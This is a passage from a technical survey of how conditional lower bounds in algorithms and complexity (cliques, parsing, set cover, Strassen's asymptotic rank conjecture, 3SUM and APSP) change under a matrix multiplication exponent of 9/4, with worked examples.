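2. Guess how many cut edges each pair of groups contributes. Edges inside a group count towards one of its pairs, chosen in advance.
3. Join two nodes from different groups if their assignments produce exactly the guessed number for that pair.
4. Look for a triangle. If there is one, its three nodes give an assignment of all n vertices with the guessed total.

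If the original graph is a triangle, each group is a single vertex and the new graph has six nodes. The guess (1,1,1) requires each vertex to be on a different side from both others, which is impossible with two sides, so the new graph has no triangle for that guess. The guess (1,1,0) gives a triangle, so the maximum cut has two edges.

The number of guesses is polynomial in n, so the total time is 2^(ωn/3) up to smaller factors. With ω = 9/4 this is 2^(3n/4), or about 1.682^n, compared with 1.730^n in August 2026. For n = 60, 2^(3n/4) is about 3.5 × 10¹³, while there are about 10¹⁸ assignments. The method also needs a lot of memory, since its matrices have about 2^(2n/3) entries.

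### What the hypotheses now claim

The triangle hypothesis is that detecting a triangle takes n^(ω−o(1)) time on a word RAM, which is now n^(9/4−o(1)). OpenAI's lower bound for circuits does not prove this hypothesis. Like the conjecture about computing the rank, the hypothesis would have been trivially true if ω had been 2.

The k-clique hypothesis is the corresponding claim for larger cliques, and it comes in two forms. *The Role of Regularity in (Hyper-)Clique Detection* (2025) states for each k separately that n^(ωk/3) is the best possible time. *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* focuses on large k and states that no algorithm takes f(k)·n^((ω/3−ε)k+c) time, for any function f and constants c and ε > 0. With ω = 9/4, the hypothesis would require the coefficient of k in the exponent to be at least 3/4.

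This second form is false. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space*, report that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir have an algorithm that counts k-cliques in n^((ω/3−c)k) time for all sufficiently large k, where c is a positive constant independent of k and ω. With ω = 9/4, the running time is n^((3/4−c)k), so the first form of the hypothesis also fails for large k. The algorithm does not refute the hypothesis for k = 3, and n^(9/4) is still the best known bound for triangles.

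The result also improves the bound for maximum cut from 2^(3n/4) to about 2^((3/4−c)n). With k groups instead of three, Williams's reduction produces polynomially many k-clique problems on about 2^(n/k) nodes. Vassilevska Williams and Zamir's algorithm solves them all within the new bound.

Jabal Ameli and colleagues use a related idea to find 6-cliques with very little memory. They write each vertex as a string of digits and make copies of four of the vertices. Some edge tests use the originals and others use the copies, which are required to equal the originals. For two digits x and y with copies x′ and y′, this requirement is a table with a row for each (x,y), a column for each (x′,y′), ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If there are q possible digits, the table has rank q², so it takes q² terms to write it as a sum of products, each with one factor for the originals and one for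 the copies.

Subtracting the table for the swapped requirement, x = y′ and y = x′, leaves a table of rank q(q−1)/2, which is less than half of q². For binary digits, the rank drops from 4 to 1, because the only nonzero rows are those for (0,1) and (1,0), and each is the negative of the other. The algorithm still has to add the swapped table back, but that table restricts which originals and copies can occur together, which saves time in a different way. For each set of swapped positions, the algorithm uses the faster of the two methods.

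In total, this takes n^(6−1/32) time, up to logarithmic factors, and O(log n) memory. That is far slower than n^4.5, but it is the first algorithm for cliques of a fixed size k to beat n^k by a fixed power of n in so little memory. With Williams's reduction for six groups, it solves maximum cut in O(1.994^n) time and polynomial space.

Another lower bound for cliques has lost its basis, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula built from clauses of three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables. It implies that no algorithm can find a k-clique in f(k)·n^o(k) time for any computable function f. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts.

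### Parsing

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings from smaller parts, such as the syntax rules of a programming language. Recognition means deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string of length N. The textbook method determines, for each substring, which grammar symbols can produce it. A symbol X can produce the substring from i to j if the grammar has a rule X → YZ, Y can produce the part from i to some k, and Z can produce the part from k to j.

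Trying every k takes about N³ steps. But the search over k has the same form as a Boolean matrix product, with one matrix for Y and another for Z. The results for long substrings depend on those for shorter ones, so a single product is not enough. In 1975, Leslie Valiant arranged the computation so that recognition still takes about as long as multiplying two N×N matrices. With ω = 9/4, the upper bound becomes N^(9/4+o(1)).

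Amir Abboud, Arturs Backurs and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved a matching conditional lower bound in 2015. They turn a graph with n vertices into a string of length about n^(k/3+1), which a fixed grammar can produce exactly when the graph has a k-clique. The string lists the graph's cliques of size k/3 three times. The grammar selects one clique from each list and checks that the three together form a k-clique by comparing nested pieces of the string, as a parser matches brackets.

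A parser that runs in N^(9/4−ε) time would therefore find k-cliques in time

n^((k/3+1)(9/4−ε)).

For large k, the extra 1 in the exponent hardly matters, so this is faster than n^(3k/4). With ε = 0.1, this first happens at k = 66, where the exponent is 23 × 2.15 = 49.45 instead of 49.5. The k-clique hypothesis therefore rules out an N^(ω−ε) algorithm for recognition, as Algorithm Wiki's *k-Clique (Clique Problems)* states.

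The argument works only for large k, where the hypothesis fails. A parser slightly faster than N^(9/4) would no longer imply a surprisingly fast clique algorithm, so 9/4 is now only an upper bound for parsing. The reduction is still valid, so if someone proved that k-cliques take at least n^((3/4−c)k) time for some c and all large k, parsing would take at least about N^(9/4−3c).

### Kratsch and Spinrad's graph problems

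Dieter Kratsch and Jeremy Spinrad studied a group of problems in 2003 that seemed to need more time than a matrix product. Several of them ask what remains connected after removing a vertex and its neighbours:

- An extremity is a vertex whose removal, together with all its neighbours, leaves a connected graph.
- A star cutset is a set of vertices whose removal disconnects the graph, with one member adjacent to all the others.
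- A two-pair consists of two vertices for which every path without shortcuts has exactly two edges.
- An asteroidal triple consists of three vertices, no two of them adjacent, such that any two are joined by a path that avoids the neighbours of the third. Graphs without such a triple are called AT-free.

In the path 1–2–3–4–5, for example, vertex 1 is an extremity, because removing 1 and 2 leaves the connected path 3–4–5. Vertex 3 is not, because removing 2, 3 and 4 leaves vertices 1 and 5 disconnected.

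Kratsch and Spinrad's algorithm for AT-free graphs took O(n^2.82) time, and their algorithms for the other problems took O(n^2.79). A small change to the latter reduces their time to about n^((3+ω)/2), which would now be n^2.625. Nogler, Totschnig and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) reduced all these running times to n^ω up to logarithmic factors, which is now n^(9/4+o(1)).

The central step in their algorithms takes a graph and a family of vertex sets and finds the connected components of the subgraph that each set induces. Nogler and colleagues prove that for s sets and n vertices, this is equivalent to multiplying an s by n Boolean matrix by an n by n one, up to logarithmic factors. With the new rectangular exponents, this step takes n^(2+o(1)) time for up to √n sets.

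One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. Given Boolean matrices A and B, let G be the graph with a vertex for each row k and each column j of B, and an edge between k and j when b_kj = 1. For each row i of A, let S_i contain all the column vertices and the row vertices k with a_ik = 1. In the subgraph induced by S_i, column vertex j is isolated exactly when no k has a_ik = b_kj = 1, so the connected components give row i of the product AB.

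For the lower bounds, Kratsch and Spinrad used three source problems. Each asks for a vertex x whose neighbours have a certain property.

| Source problem | What it asks for | Problems that inherit its lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | A vertex with two adjacent neighbours | Recognizing AT-free graphs, finding all extremities |
| Dominated vertex | A vertex whose neighbours are all equal or adjacent to some other vertex y | Finding a two-pair or a star cutset |
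| Simplicial vertex | A vertex whose neighbours are all adjacent to one another | Finding a cutset that is a clique |

If all three source problems take n^(9/4−o(1)) time on a word RAM, the new algorithms are optimal up to factors of n^o(1). These assumptions are separate because nobody has found reductions between the source problems that preserve the exponent ω. The new algorithm for large cliques does not affect the assumptions.

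Nogler and colleagues also improve an algorithm that keeps finding simplicial vertices as vertices are deleted. With Δ as a parameter, it takes n/Δ products of shape n by Δ by n, plus about n²Δ steps on dense graphs. The two terms balance as they do in Zwick's algorithm for directed distances, so the exponent falls from 2.5275 to 2.5. They also discuss the problem of deciding whether two given vertices are joined by a path without shortcuts that is not a shortest path. The best algorithm takes n^(2ω) time, which is now n^4.5, while the triangle hypothesis gives a lower bound of only n^(9/4−o(1)).

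### The conjecture about combinatorial algorithms

Many lower bounds of n^(3−o(1)) for Boolean products and triangles apply only to "combinatorial" algorithms, so they do not contradict fast matrix multiplication. The term has no agreed definition, but it excludes methods like Strassen's, which add and subtract products so that unwanted terms cancel. The Boolean matrix multiplication conjecture is that no combinatorial algorithm multiplies Boolean matrices in truly subcubic time. The conjecture does not involve ω, so it is the same whether ω is 2, 9/4 or 2.37.

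A reduction by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams shows that the conjecture has equivalent versions for Boolean products and for triangles. To compute a Boolean product AB, take the usual graph with layers for i, k and j, and add an edge between every i and every j. A triangle shows that entry (i,j) of the product is 1. Divide each layer into n^(2/3) blocks of n^(1/3) vertices, and search each of the n² triples of blocks for a triangle. Whenever a search finds a triangle, record a 1 in entry (i,j), delete the edge ij and search the same triple again. This takes at most 2n² searches, because each one either records a new entry or finishes a triple.

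If triangle detection takes n^(3−δ) time, each of the reduction's n² searches takes n^(1−δ/3) time and the Boolean product takes n^(3−δ/3). Any truly subcubic algorithm for triangle detection therefore gives one for Boolean products. But the reduction is too weak to be useful for exponents near 9/4. Even triangle detection in n² time would only give Boolean products in n^(8/3) time, so the triangle hypothesis does not follow from the assumption that Boolean products take n^(9/4−o(1)) time.

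*Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* gives the fastest combinatorial algorithm, which is not truly subcubic. The algorithm divides the graph into pieces and searches the sparse ones directly. In the rest, edges are spread so evenly that almost every pair of vertices from two of the layers has a common neighbour in the third. If there are more edges between those two layers than pairs without a common neighbour, at least one edge lies in a triangle.

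In *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection*, Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) use the conjecture to study graphs that do not contain a fixed pattern H with v vertices and e edges. They start with an arbitrary graph G and a random graph F on the same n vertices, which includes each possible edge with probability about n^(−v/e). At this density, they can choose F to contain no copy of H. They then keep only the edges of G that are also in F, so the resulting graph contains no copy of H.

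A particular triangle of G survives with probability p³. Repeating the step about 1/p³ = n^(3v/e) times, with the vertices of F shuffled at random, therefore preserves every triangle at least once with high probability. A fast algorithm for graphs without H would then find triangles in all graphs. Under the conjecture, combinatorial algorithms for graphs without H need

n^(3−3v/e−o(1))

time if e > 3v. For instance, a clique of 13 vertices has 78 edges, so 3v/e = 1/2 and the lower bound is n^(2.5−o(1)).

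The reduction does not depend on the type of algorithm. For algorithms that may use fast matrix multiplication, the triangle hypothesis gives a lower bound of n^(9/4−3v/e−o(1)). This exceeds n² only if e > 12v, so the pattern must be much denser. A clique must have at least 26 vertices to meet this condition, and a clique of 41 vertices gives a lower bound of n^(2.1−o(1)).

Abboud and colleagues also prove lower bounds for graphs whose distances have a simple structure. They measure this by the size of the largest set of vertices in which every subset can be cut out by a ball (all vertices within some distance of a centre). If this set has at most d vertices, combinatorial algorithms for triangles and for unweighted distances need n^(3−O(1/d)) time when d is large. The lower bound does not cover planar graphs, where d is at most 4.

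*Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths* (2026) uses a stronger assumption, that no combinatorial algorithm finds k-cliques in n^(k−ε) time for any k ≥ 3. The n^5.97 algorithm for 6-cliques refutes this assumption if it counts as combinatorial, but that is unclear because the term has no definition. The algorithm uses no matrix products and almost no memory, but it relies on terms that cancel. Either way, it does not refute the conjecture about triangles, because a faster algorithm for 6-cliques does not give one for triangles.

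### Matching

A running time of n^ω may also be out of date because a different method is now faster, as with finding a maximum matching. In 1947, William Tutte found an algebraic test for perfect matchings, which pair up all the vertices. His test uses a matrix with a variable x_ij in position (i,j) and −x_ij in position (j,i) for each edge ij with i < j, and zeros elsewhere. The determinant is a nonzero polynomial exactly when the graph has a perfect matching. For a single triangle, the determinant is x₁₂x₂₃x₁₃ − x₁₂x₂₃x₁₃ = 0, which is correct because three vertices cannot be paired up.

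As with reachability, a program can substitute random numbers for the variables. With high probability, the rank of the resulting matrix is twice the size of a maximum matching. In 2004, Marcin Mucha and Piotr Sankowski showed how to find the matching itself in n^ω time as well. With ω = 9/4, this is n^(9/4+o(1)).

This was already no longer the best bound for bipartite graphs, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between them. Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues proved in 2022 that computing a maximum flow takes m^(1+o(1)) time in graphs with m edges and moderately sized integer capacities. Bipartite matching is a special case, and m is at most n², so it takes at most n^(2+o(1)) time. For general graphs, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a paper titled "Almost-linear-time exact matching and prescribed-degree factors in general graphs". An almost-linear algorithm for maximum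 matching would also take at most n^(2+o(1)) time on these graphs.

Faster matching algorithms also weaken Bafna and Vyas's case for their rank conjecture, because a rank algorithm with an exponent between 2 and 9/4 would no longer speed up matching in bipartite graphs.

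## Finding the results that assumed ω = 2

Papers often mention the case ω = 2 to show how good a result could become. "If ω = 2" introduces an assumption that is now false. "Even if ω = 2" marks a claim that holds for every possible ω, so it is still valid. "Tight if ω = 2" means that an upper and a lower bound would match at ω = 2. At ω = 9/4 there is a gap between them that one can compute. Some papers make the assumption indirectly, as α = 1 or as a conjecture about tensors or groups that implies ω = 2.

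### An example of each phrase

Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a 2026 theorem by Fischer about two hypotheses on computing all-pairs distances, that weighted distances take n^(3−o(1)) time and that no algorithm for unweighted directed distances is polynomially faster than Zwick's. Fischer proved that the hypotheses are equivalent if ω = 2 and a conjecture in combinatorics holds. A 2021 result had already shown one direction, that any truly subcubic algorithm for weighted distances gives a faster one for unweighted directed distances. Because ω = 9/4, Fischer's theorem no longer applies. Both hypotheses have since turned out to be false, so they are trivially equivalent, but the theorem cannot turn further progress on unweighted distances into progress on weighted ones.

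A result that assumed ω = 2 may still hold. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also state the n^2.5 bound for Zwick's algorithm with the condition "if ω = 2", but the bound holds anyway because ω(1/2) = 2. It is therefore worth checking the shapes of the matrices multiplied in a proof. For a shape (a,b,c) with a ≥ b ≥ c and c ≤ ab/(a+b), the exponent is the same as it would be if ω were 2.

The other two phrases both fit the problem of deciding for every edge of a sparse graph whether it lies in a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that, "even if ω = 2", the standard method takes m^(4/3) time for m edges. Its exponent, 2ω/(ω+1), grows with ω, so 4/3 is a valid limit on the method for every ω. The actual exponent is 18/13. The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses implied a lower bound of m^(4/3−o(1)), so the method was tight if ω = 2. With ω = 9/4, the gap is

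18/13 − 4/3 = 54/39 − 52/39 = 2/39 ≈ 0.051.

Since both hypotheses are false, that lower bound has also lost its basis.

For rectangular products, Zhou writes the exponent in a form that shows the gap directly. If a ≥ b ≥ c and c is above the threshold ab/(a+b), then

ω(a,b,c) = a + b + (c(a+b) − ab)²/(4abc).

The first part, a + b, is the exponent that ω = 2 would give, and the fraction is how much the full exponent exceeds that. The fraction is 1/4 for square matrices, 1/8 for the shape (2,1,1) used to find 4-cliques, and 1/3 for the shape (3,2,2) used to find 7-cliques.

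### Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture

The most influential assumption that implies ω = 2 is Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture of 1994. It concerns three-dimensional tensors over the complex numbers that have the same dimension N on each side and meet two conditions:

- The tensor is concise, which means that no linear change of variables on any side makes one of the variables disappear.
- The tensor is tight, which means that, after a suitable change of variables, one can label the variables on each side with distinct integers so that the three labels in every term add up to zero.

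The conjecture is that every such tensor has asymptotic rank N, the lowest possible for a concise tensor. An extended version drops the second condition.

The tensor for multiplying 2 by 2 matrices meets both conditions. Its terms are a_ij·b_jk·c_ki, where c_ki stands for an entry of the output and the indices are 0 or 1. Each side has N = 4 variables, and none of them can be removed. For tightness, use the labels

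- i − 2j for a_ij
- 2j − 3k for b_jk
- 3k − i for c_ki

The three labels in each term cancel, and the four labels on each side are distinct. For example, the first matrix has labels 0, 1, −2 and −1.

The conjecture therefore predicts an asymptotic rank of 4, but the true value is 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.757. OpenAI's theorem holds over every field, including the complex numbers, so both versions of the conjecture are false. For n by n matrices, the dimension is N = n² and the asymptotic rank is n^(9/4) = N^(9/8).

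Some tensors exceed the prediction by even more. Zhou shows this with the same geometry of wires used to explain the number 9/4. Any tensor of dimension N can be produced by joining three wires of dimension N at a centre and applying a suitable linear map there. For a given spectral point, the highest value of any such tensor is N to the power of the total wire length, with the centre placed to minimise this length. The tripod behind ω = 9/4 has three arms of length 3/8 after rescaling, so the total is 9/8. A different spectral point places the corners in an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2/3, so each corner is 2/(3√3) from the centre and the total is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Alman, Michałek and Vassilevska Williams proved that no tensor of dimension N has an asymptotic rank above N^1.195.

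### Set cover

The set cover problem is to decide, given a family of subsets of an n-element universe and a number t, whether t of the subsets together contain every element. The standard algorithm takes about 2^n time. The set cover conjecture is that this base of 2 cannot be improved even if the sets are small: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves all instances with sets of at most k elements in (2−ε)^n time, up to factors polynomial in n and linear in the number of sets.

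Björklund and Kaski (2023), in *The Asymptotic Rank Conjecture and the Set Cover Conjecture*, proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true. Kevin Pratt's *A stronger connection between the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover* (2023) simplified the proof and derived a much faster set cover algorithm from the asymptotic rank conjecture. For sets of bounded size, the algorithm would take (3/2^(2/3) + ε)^n time, or about 1.89^n.

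The idea is to divide the universe into three equal parts. First add all subsets of the given sets to the family, so that any cover can be replaced by one without overlaps. Because the sets are small, one can then group the sets of a solution into three collections that each cover about n/3 elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For every subset of up to about n/3 elements, compute the smallest number of sets that it can be divided into. There are about 1.89^n such subsets.
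2. Guess how many sets t₁, t₂ and t₃ the three parts use, with a total of at most t. Let x_A be 1 if the subset A can be divided into at most t₁ sets and 0 otherwise. Define y_B and z_C in the same way for t₂ and t₃.
3. Add up x_A·y_B·z_C over all ways to divide the universe into parts A, B and C of equal size. The sum is positive exactly when there is a solution with these numbers.

Only the third step is slow. Björklund, Kaski and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker scaling of tensors with applications to arithmetic circuits and algorithms*, call the tensor for this step the balanced tripartitioning tensor, P_d, for a universe of 3d elements. For d = 1, its six terms, x₁y₂z₃, x₁y₃z₂ and so on, sum to the permanent of a 3 by 3 matrix (the determinant without its minus signs).

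P_d is concise because any two of A, B and C determine the third. It is also tight, which we can show by labeling each subset with the sum of 2^i over its elements i and subtracting the constant total from the labels on the third side. So the asymptotic rank conjecture applied to P_d and would have made the third step about as fast as the first.

### How much of the conjecture set cover needs

The set cover algorithm requires only that P_d have low rank, which ω = 9/4 does not rule out. It does not require the conjecture to hold for matrix multiplication.

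In fact, a single value of d would be enough. Divide the universe at random into m blocks of 3d elements. The m-th Kronecker power of P_d then adds up the divisions in which every part has exactly d elements in each block. With d = 1 and two blocks, for example, this covers 36 of the 90 ways to divide six elements into three labelled pairs. For a given solution, a random choice of blocks works with probability at least (2/(9d))^m, so about (9d/2)^m attempts are enough. If P_d has rank R, the total is about (R·9d/2)^m operations. Since 2^n = 8^(dm), this beats 2^n if

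R < (2/(9d))·8^d,

which is the threshold that Pratt gives for refuting the set cover conjecture. The known upper bound on R is 8^d/2.

This threshold determines how large the missing identity would have to be. The rank of P_d is at least its dimension, the number of ways to choose d elements from 3d. The threshold first exceeds the dimension at d = 12, where the dimension is about 1.25 billion, the threshold is 1.27 billion, and the known bound is 34 billion. The gap between the dimension and the threshold is larger for larger d.

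We can also state the requirement in terms of asymptotic rank. The table shows how different ranks would affect the running time, where N is the dimension, about 1.89^n.

| Asymptotic rank of the tripartitioning tensor | Resulting time for set cover |
|---|---|
| N, as Strassen conjectured | 1.890^n |
| N^1.089 | 2^n |
| N^1.125, as for matrix multiplication | 2.046^n |
| N^1.195, the bound proved for all tensors | 2.140^n |

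The general bound of N^1.195 is therefore too weak to speed up set cover, which would require this tensor's exponent to be below 1.089. Pratt's result also shows that the set cover conjecture implies an exponent above 1.08. Before November, that would have contradicted Strassen's conjecture, but the matrix multiplication tensor is now a proven example with exponent 1.125.

*Faster algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors in low dimension* (2025) extends the conditional speed-up to families with sets of any size. If a solution contains a large set, an algorithm can guess that set and solve the rest on a smaller universe. The same paper relates set cover to finding k vectors of zeros and ones with no coordinate where all of them are 1, which means their zeros together cover every coordinate.

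### The set cover conjecture after the fall of ETH

The new satisfiability algorithms also affect set cover. Björklund and Kaski recount that researchers had conjectured that the hardness of set cover follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which says that the time needed to solve satisfiability on n variables approaches 2^n as the clauses get wider. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 also refute SETH, because they run in 2^o(n) time for every fixed clause width. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic found these algorithms independently.

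*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists set cover with sets of at most k elements among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. That alone does not refute the set cover conjecture, which concerns running time as a function of the number of elements, n. The obvious formula has one variable per set, and there can be on the order of n^k sets. If a family has O(n) sets, the formula has O(n) variables and clauses, so the new algorithms solve the problem in 2^o(n) time. For larger families, the conjecture remains open.

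The hypothesis proposed to replace ETH is too weak to support a lower bound with a base of exactly 2. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that an older Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Lower bounds of this kind cannot distinguish 1.89^n from 2^n.

### Permanents and chromatic numbers

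A low rank for P_d would also speed up computing the permanent of an n by n matrix. The best general method, Ryser's formula, takes about 2^n operations. Suppose we divide the rows into three equal groups. Let x_A be the permanent of the first group restricted to the columns in A, and let y_B and z_C be the same for the second and third groups. The full permanent is the sum of x_A·y_B·z_C over all ways to divide the columns into three equal parts A, B and C.

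Björklund and colleagues prove that if P_d has sufficiently low rank for one large constant d, then the permanent has circuits exponentially smaller than Ryser's. They build the tensors for large n out of Kronecker powers of P_d, using Steinitz's lemma on ordering vectors so that their partial sums stay small. OpenAI's proof that permanents need circuits of more than polynomial size does not exclude this improvement, because its lower bound, as Zhou states it, grows roughly like exp((log n)²/(log log n)²), far more slowly than 2^n.

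The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two adjacent vertices different colours. The standard algorithm computes it in about 2^n time. *Fast Deterministic Chromatic Number under the Asymptotic Rank Conjecture* (2024) derives an O(1.99982^n)-time algorithm from Strassen's conjecture. The saving is small because one colour can occur on many vertices, so the colours cannot always be split into three groups that cover equal numbers of vertices. The algorithm therefore uses a tensor for unequal divisions, in which no part contains more than a fraction τ of the vertices. If τ is close to 1/2, the tensor has almost 2^n variables on each side. Here too, the algorithm needs low asymptotic rank only for this family of tensors, and these tensors may still have it.

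If the number of colours is fixed, the satisfiability algorithms are already much faster. With four colours, two bits describe the colour of a vertex, and each edge needs one four-variable clause per colour. The formula has 2n variables, so the algorithms of October 2026 find a colouring in 2^o(n) time. The same encoding works for any fixed number of colours.

But the chromatic number can grow with n, and a coloring can then take up to about n log₂ n bits. OpenAI's running time for v variables has an exponent on the order of v/√(log v). For v = n log n, the exponent is about n√(log n), so the running time is worse than 2^n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution has to be connected. A better reduction can sometimes avoid it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one for turning a graph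 into separate cliques by changing at most k edges, where the number of cliques is also unlimited. The resulting algorithm takes 2^o(k) time, up to factors polynomial in n.

### Graph tensors and maximum cuts

Matrix multiplication belongs to a family called graph tensors, where it corresponds to the triangle. Each vertex of the graph stands for one side of the tensor, and each edge stands for an index shared by its two endpoints. If every index has n values, the asymptotic rank is n raised to some exponent. This exponent is at least the size of the graph's maximum cut, because dividing the vertices into two groups turns the tensor into a matrix whose rank is n raised to the number of edges between the groups.

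Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam asked whether a graph's maximum cut always equals its exponent. The triangle has maximum cut 2 and exponent ω, so a positive answer would have implied ω = 2. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) discusses this question. Because ω = 9/4, the triangle is now a counterexample. Both the implication and ω = 9/4 hold over any field.

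Other counterexamples come from merging a graph's vertices into three groups, which turns the graph into a triangle with weighted edges. In a cycle of five vertices, grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth puts three edges between those two groups and one edge between each group and the fifth vertex. The corresponding matrix product has exponent ω(3,1,1) = 4 + 1/12 = 49/12, while the maximum cut is 4. Anand proved that this exponent is exact for the cycle. For a complete graph with k vertices, Zhou gives the exact exponent k²/4, which exceeds the maximum cut by 1/4 when k is odd.

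### Conjectures about groups

Three older proposals for reaching ω = 2 come from combinatorics and group theory. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd made the first in 1990. They considered n elements of an abelian group G for which no three disjoint subsets, not all empty, have the same sum. The integers 1 to 5 fail this condition because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3 = 5. Coppersmith and Winograd proved that ω would be 2 if such elements existed with (log |G|)/n as small as desired.

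In 2012, Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Chris Umans connected this question to sunflowers. A sunflower is three sets whose pairwise intersections are all the same set K. The n elements have 2^n subsets but only |G| possible sums, so at least 2^n/|G| subsets share a sum. If these include a sunflower, removing K from its three sets leaves three disjoint subsets with equal sums. Eric Naslund and Will Sawin proved in 2016 that any family of more than about 1.89^n subsets contains a sunflower. So |G| must be at least about (2/1.89)^n ≈ 1.058^n, and the ratio cannot become arbitrarily small. This ruled out Coppersmith and Winograd's proposal before OpenAI's theorem, which gives a second proof that it fails.

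The other two proposals are conjectures that Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Chris Umans published in 2005. Their method encodes several matrix products in one multiplication of formal sums of group elements. It works over the complex numbers, where a Fourier transform reduces such a multiplication in an abelian group G to |G| products of complex numbers.

One conjecture concerns puzzles made of words over the digits 1, 2 and 3. Cut each word of length k into three pieces, which contain the positions of its 1s, 2s and 3s. In a strong uniquely solvable puzzle, any other way of combining the pieces into rows leaves some position covered by exactly two pieces. Cohn and colleagues conjectured that such puzzles can have nearly 1.89^k words. If puzzles with about C^k words exist for large k, their method gives

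ω ≤ 3·log(m/C)/log(m−1)

for every integer m ≥ 3. With m = 3 and C = 3/2^(2/3) ≈ 1.89, the right side is 2. Since ω is 9/4, the conjecture is false, and setting m = 4 shows that C is at most 4/3^(3/4) ≈ 1.755. Jonah Blasiak and colleagues had already refuted this conjecture in 2017.

The second conjecture concerns n pairs of subsets A_i and B_i of an abelian group. Within each pair, all sums a + b must be different. In addition, a sum of elements from A_i and B_j may equal a sum of elements from A_j and B_k only if i = k. Cohn and colleagues conjectured that a group with n^(2+o(1)) elements can contain n such pairs with |A_i|·|B_i| ≥ n^(2−o(1)). If the group has n^α elements and each product |A_i|·|B_i| is at least n^β, their bound is

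ω ≤ (3α − 2)/β.

For α = β = 2, this again gives ω = 2, so the second conjecture is also false. With ω = 9/4 and β = 2, the group needs at least n^(13/6) elements, up to smaller factors. Blasiak and colleagues had excluded only groups whose elements have bounded order. The question was open for other groups, such as large cyclic ones, until OpenAI's theorem settled it.

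## Which conditional lower bounds survive the 2026 algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Many conditional lower bounds do not involve ω. A large share of these assume one of two hypotheses, one about 3SUM and the other about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both on 5 October 2026, the same month that OpenAI released its upper bound on ω. They used an algorithm discovered by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. Several other hypotheses were refuted over the following weeks, so anyone who relies on a published lower bound now has to check which hypothesis it assumes and whether that hypothesis has been refuted.

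### The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses

3SUM asks whether a list of n integers contains three that sum to zero. The textbook algorithm sorts the list and then, for each number x, moves two pointers inwards from the ends to look for two numbers that sum to −x. This takes about n steps for each x, so about n² in total. The 3SUM hypothesis was that the problem requires n^(2−o(1)) time on a word RAM, for integers of size polynomial in n.

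APSP is the problem of finding the distance between every pair of vertices in a weighted directed graph. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm of 1962 takes n³ steps, and the APSP hypothesis was that every algorithm needs n^(3−o(1)). Squaring the weight matrix about log₂ n times with the (min,+)-product gives all the distances, so a truly subcubic algorithm for that product gives one for APSP.

The direction of a reduction determines what the new algorithms imply for a related problem. Tree edit distance is the minimum total weight of the vertex deletions, insertions and relabellings that turn one labelled tree into another. It and APSP reduce to each other, so it now has an O(n^2.9995) algorithm. Finding three points on a line among n points in the plane is at least as hard as 3SUM but has no known reduction to 3SUM, so it has lost its conditional lower bound of n^(2−o(1)) without gaining a faster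 algorithm.

### From both problems to sparse triangles

3SUM and APSP both reduce to Exact Triangle, the problem of finding a triangle whose three edge weights sum to zero. For 3SUM, the reduction starts from an equivalent problem. Given numbers x_0, …, x_(n−1), are there indices i and j with x_i + x_j = x_(i+j)? Let q = √n, and write

- i = pq + r
- j = ℓq + s − r
- i + j = pq + ℓq + s

where r and s are between 0 and q − 1. For a fixed ℓ, the first index depends only on p and r, the second only on r and s, and the third only on p and s. We can therefore build a graph with a vertex for each p, each r and each s, and put the weights x_i, x_j and −x_(i+j) on its edges. A triangle of weight zero is a solution. For n = 16, i = 6 and j = 7, we have p = 1, r = 2, ℓ = 2 and s = 1, and i + j is 4 + 8 + 1 = 13.

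There are about √n values of ℓ, and each gives a graph with about 3√n vertices. An n^(3−δ)-time algorithm for Exact Triangle therefore solves 3SUM in √n·(√n)^(3−δ) = n^(2−δ/2) time.

Saha and Ye describe a method for computing the (min,+)-product of A and B that first narrows each minimum to three candidates. It halves all entries, rounds them up, and recursively computes the product of the resulting matrices. If an entry of that product is X′, the true minimum is 2X′ − 2, 2X′ − 1 or 2X′. For example, the sums 5 + 8 and 9 + 6 become 3 + 4 and 5 + 3. The smaller of the new sums is 7, so the true minimum must be 12, 13 or 14, and here it is 13. For each candidate matrix C and each pair (i,j), the method then checks whether some k satisfies a_ik + b_kj = c_ij. This is Exact Triangle with a separate answer for every edge ij.

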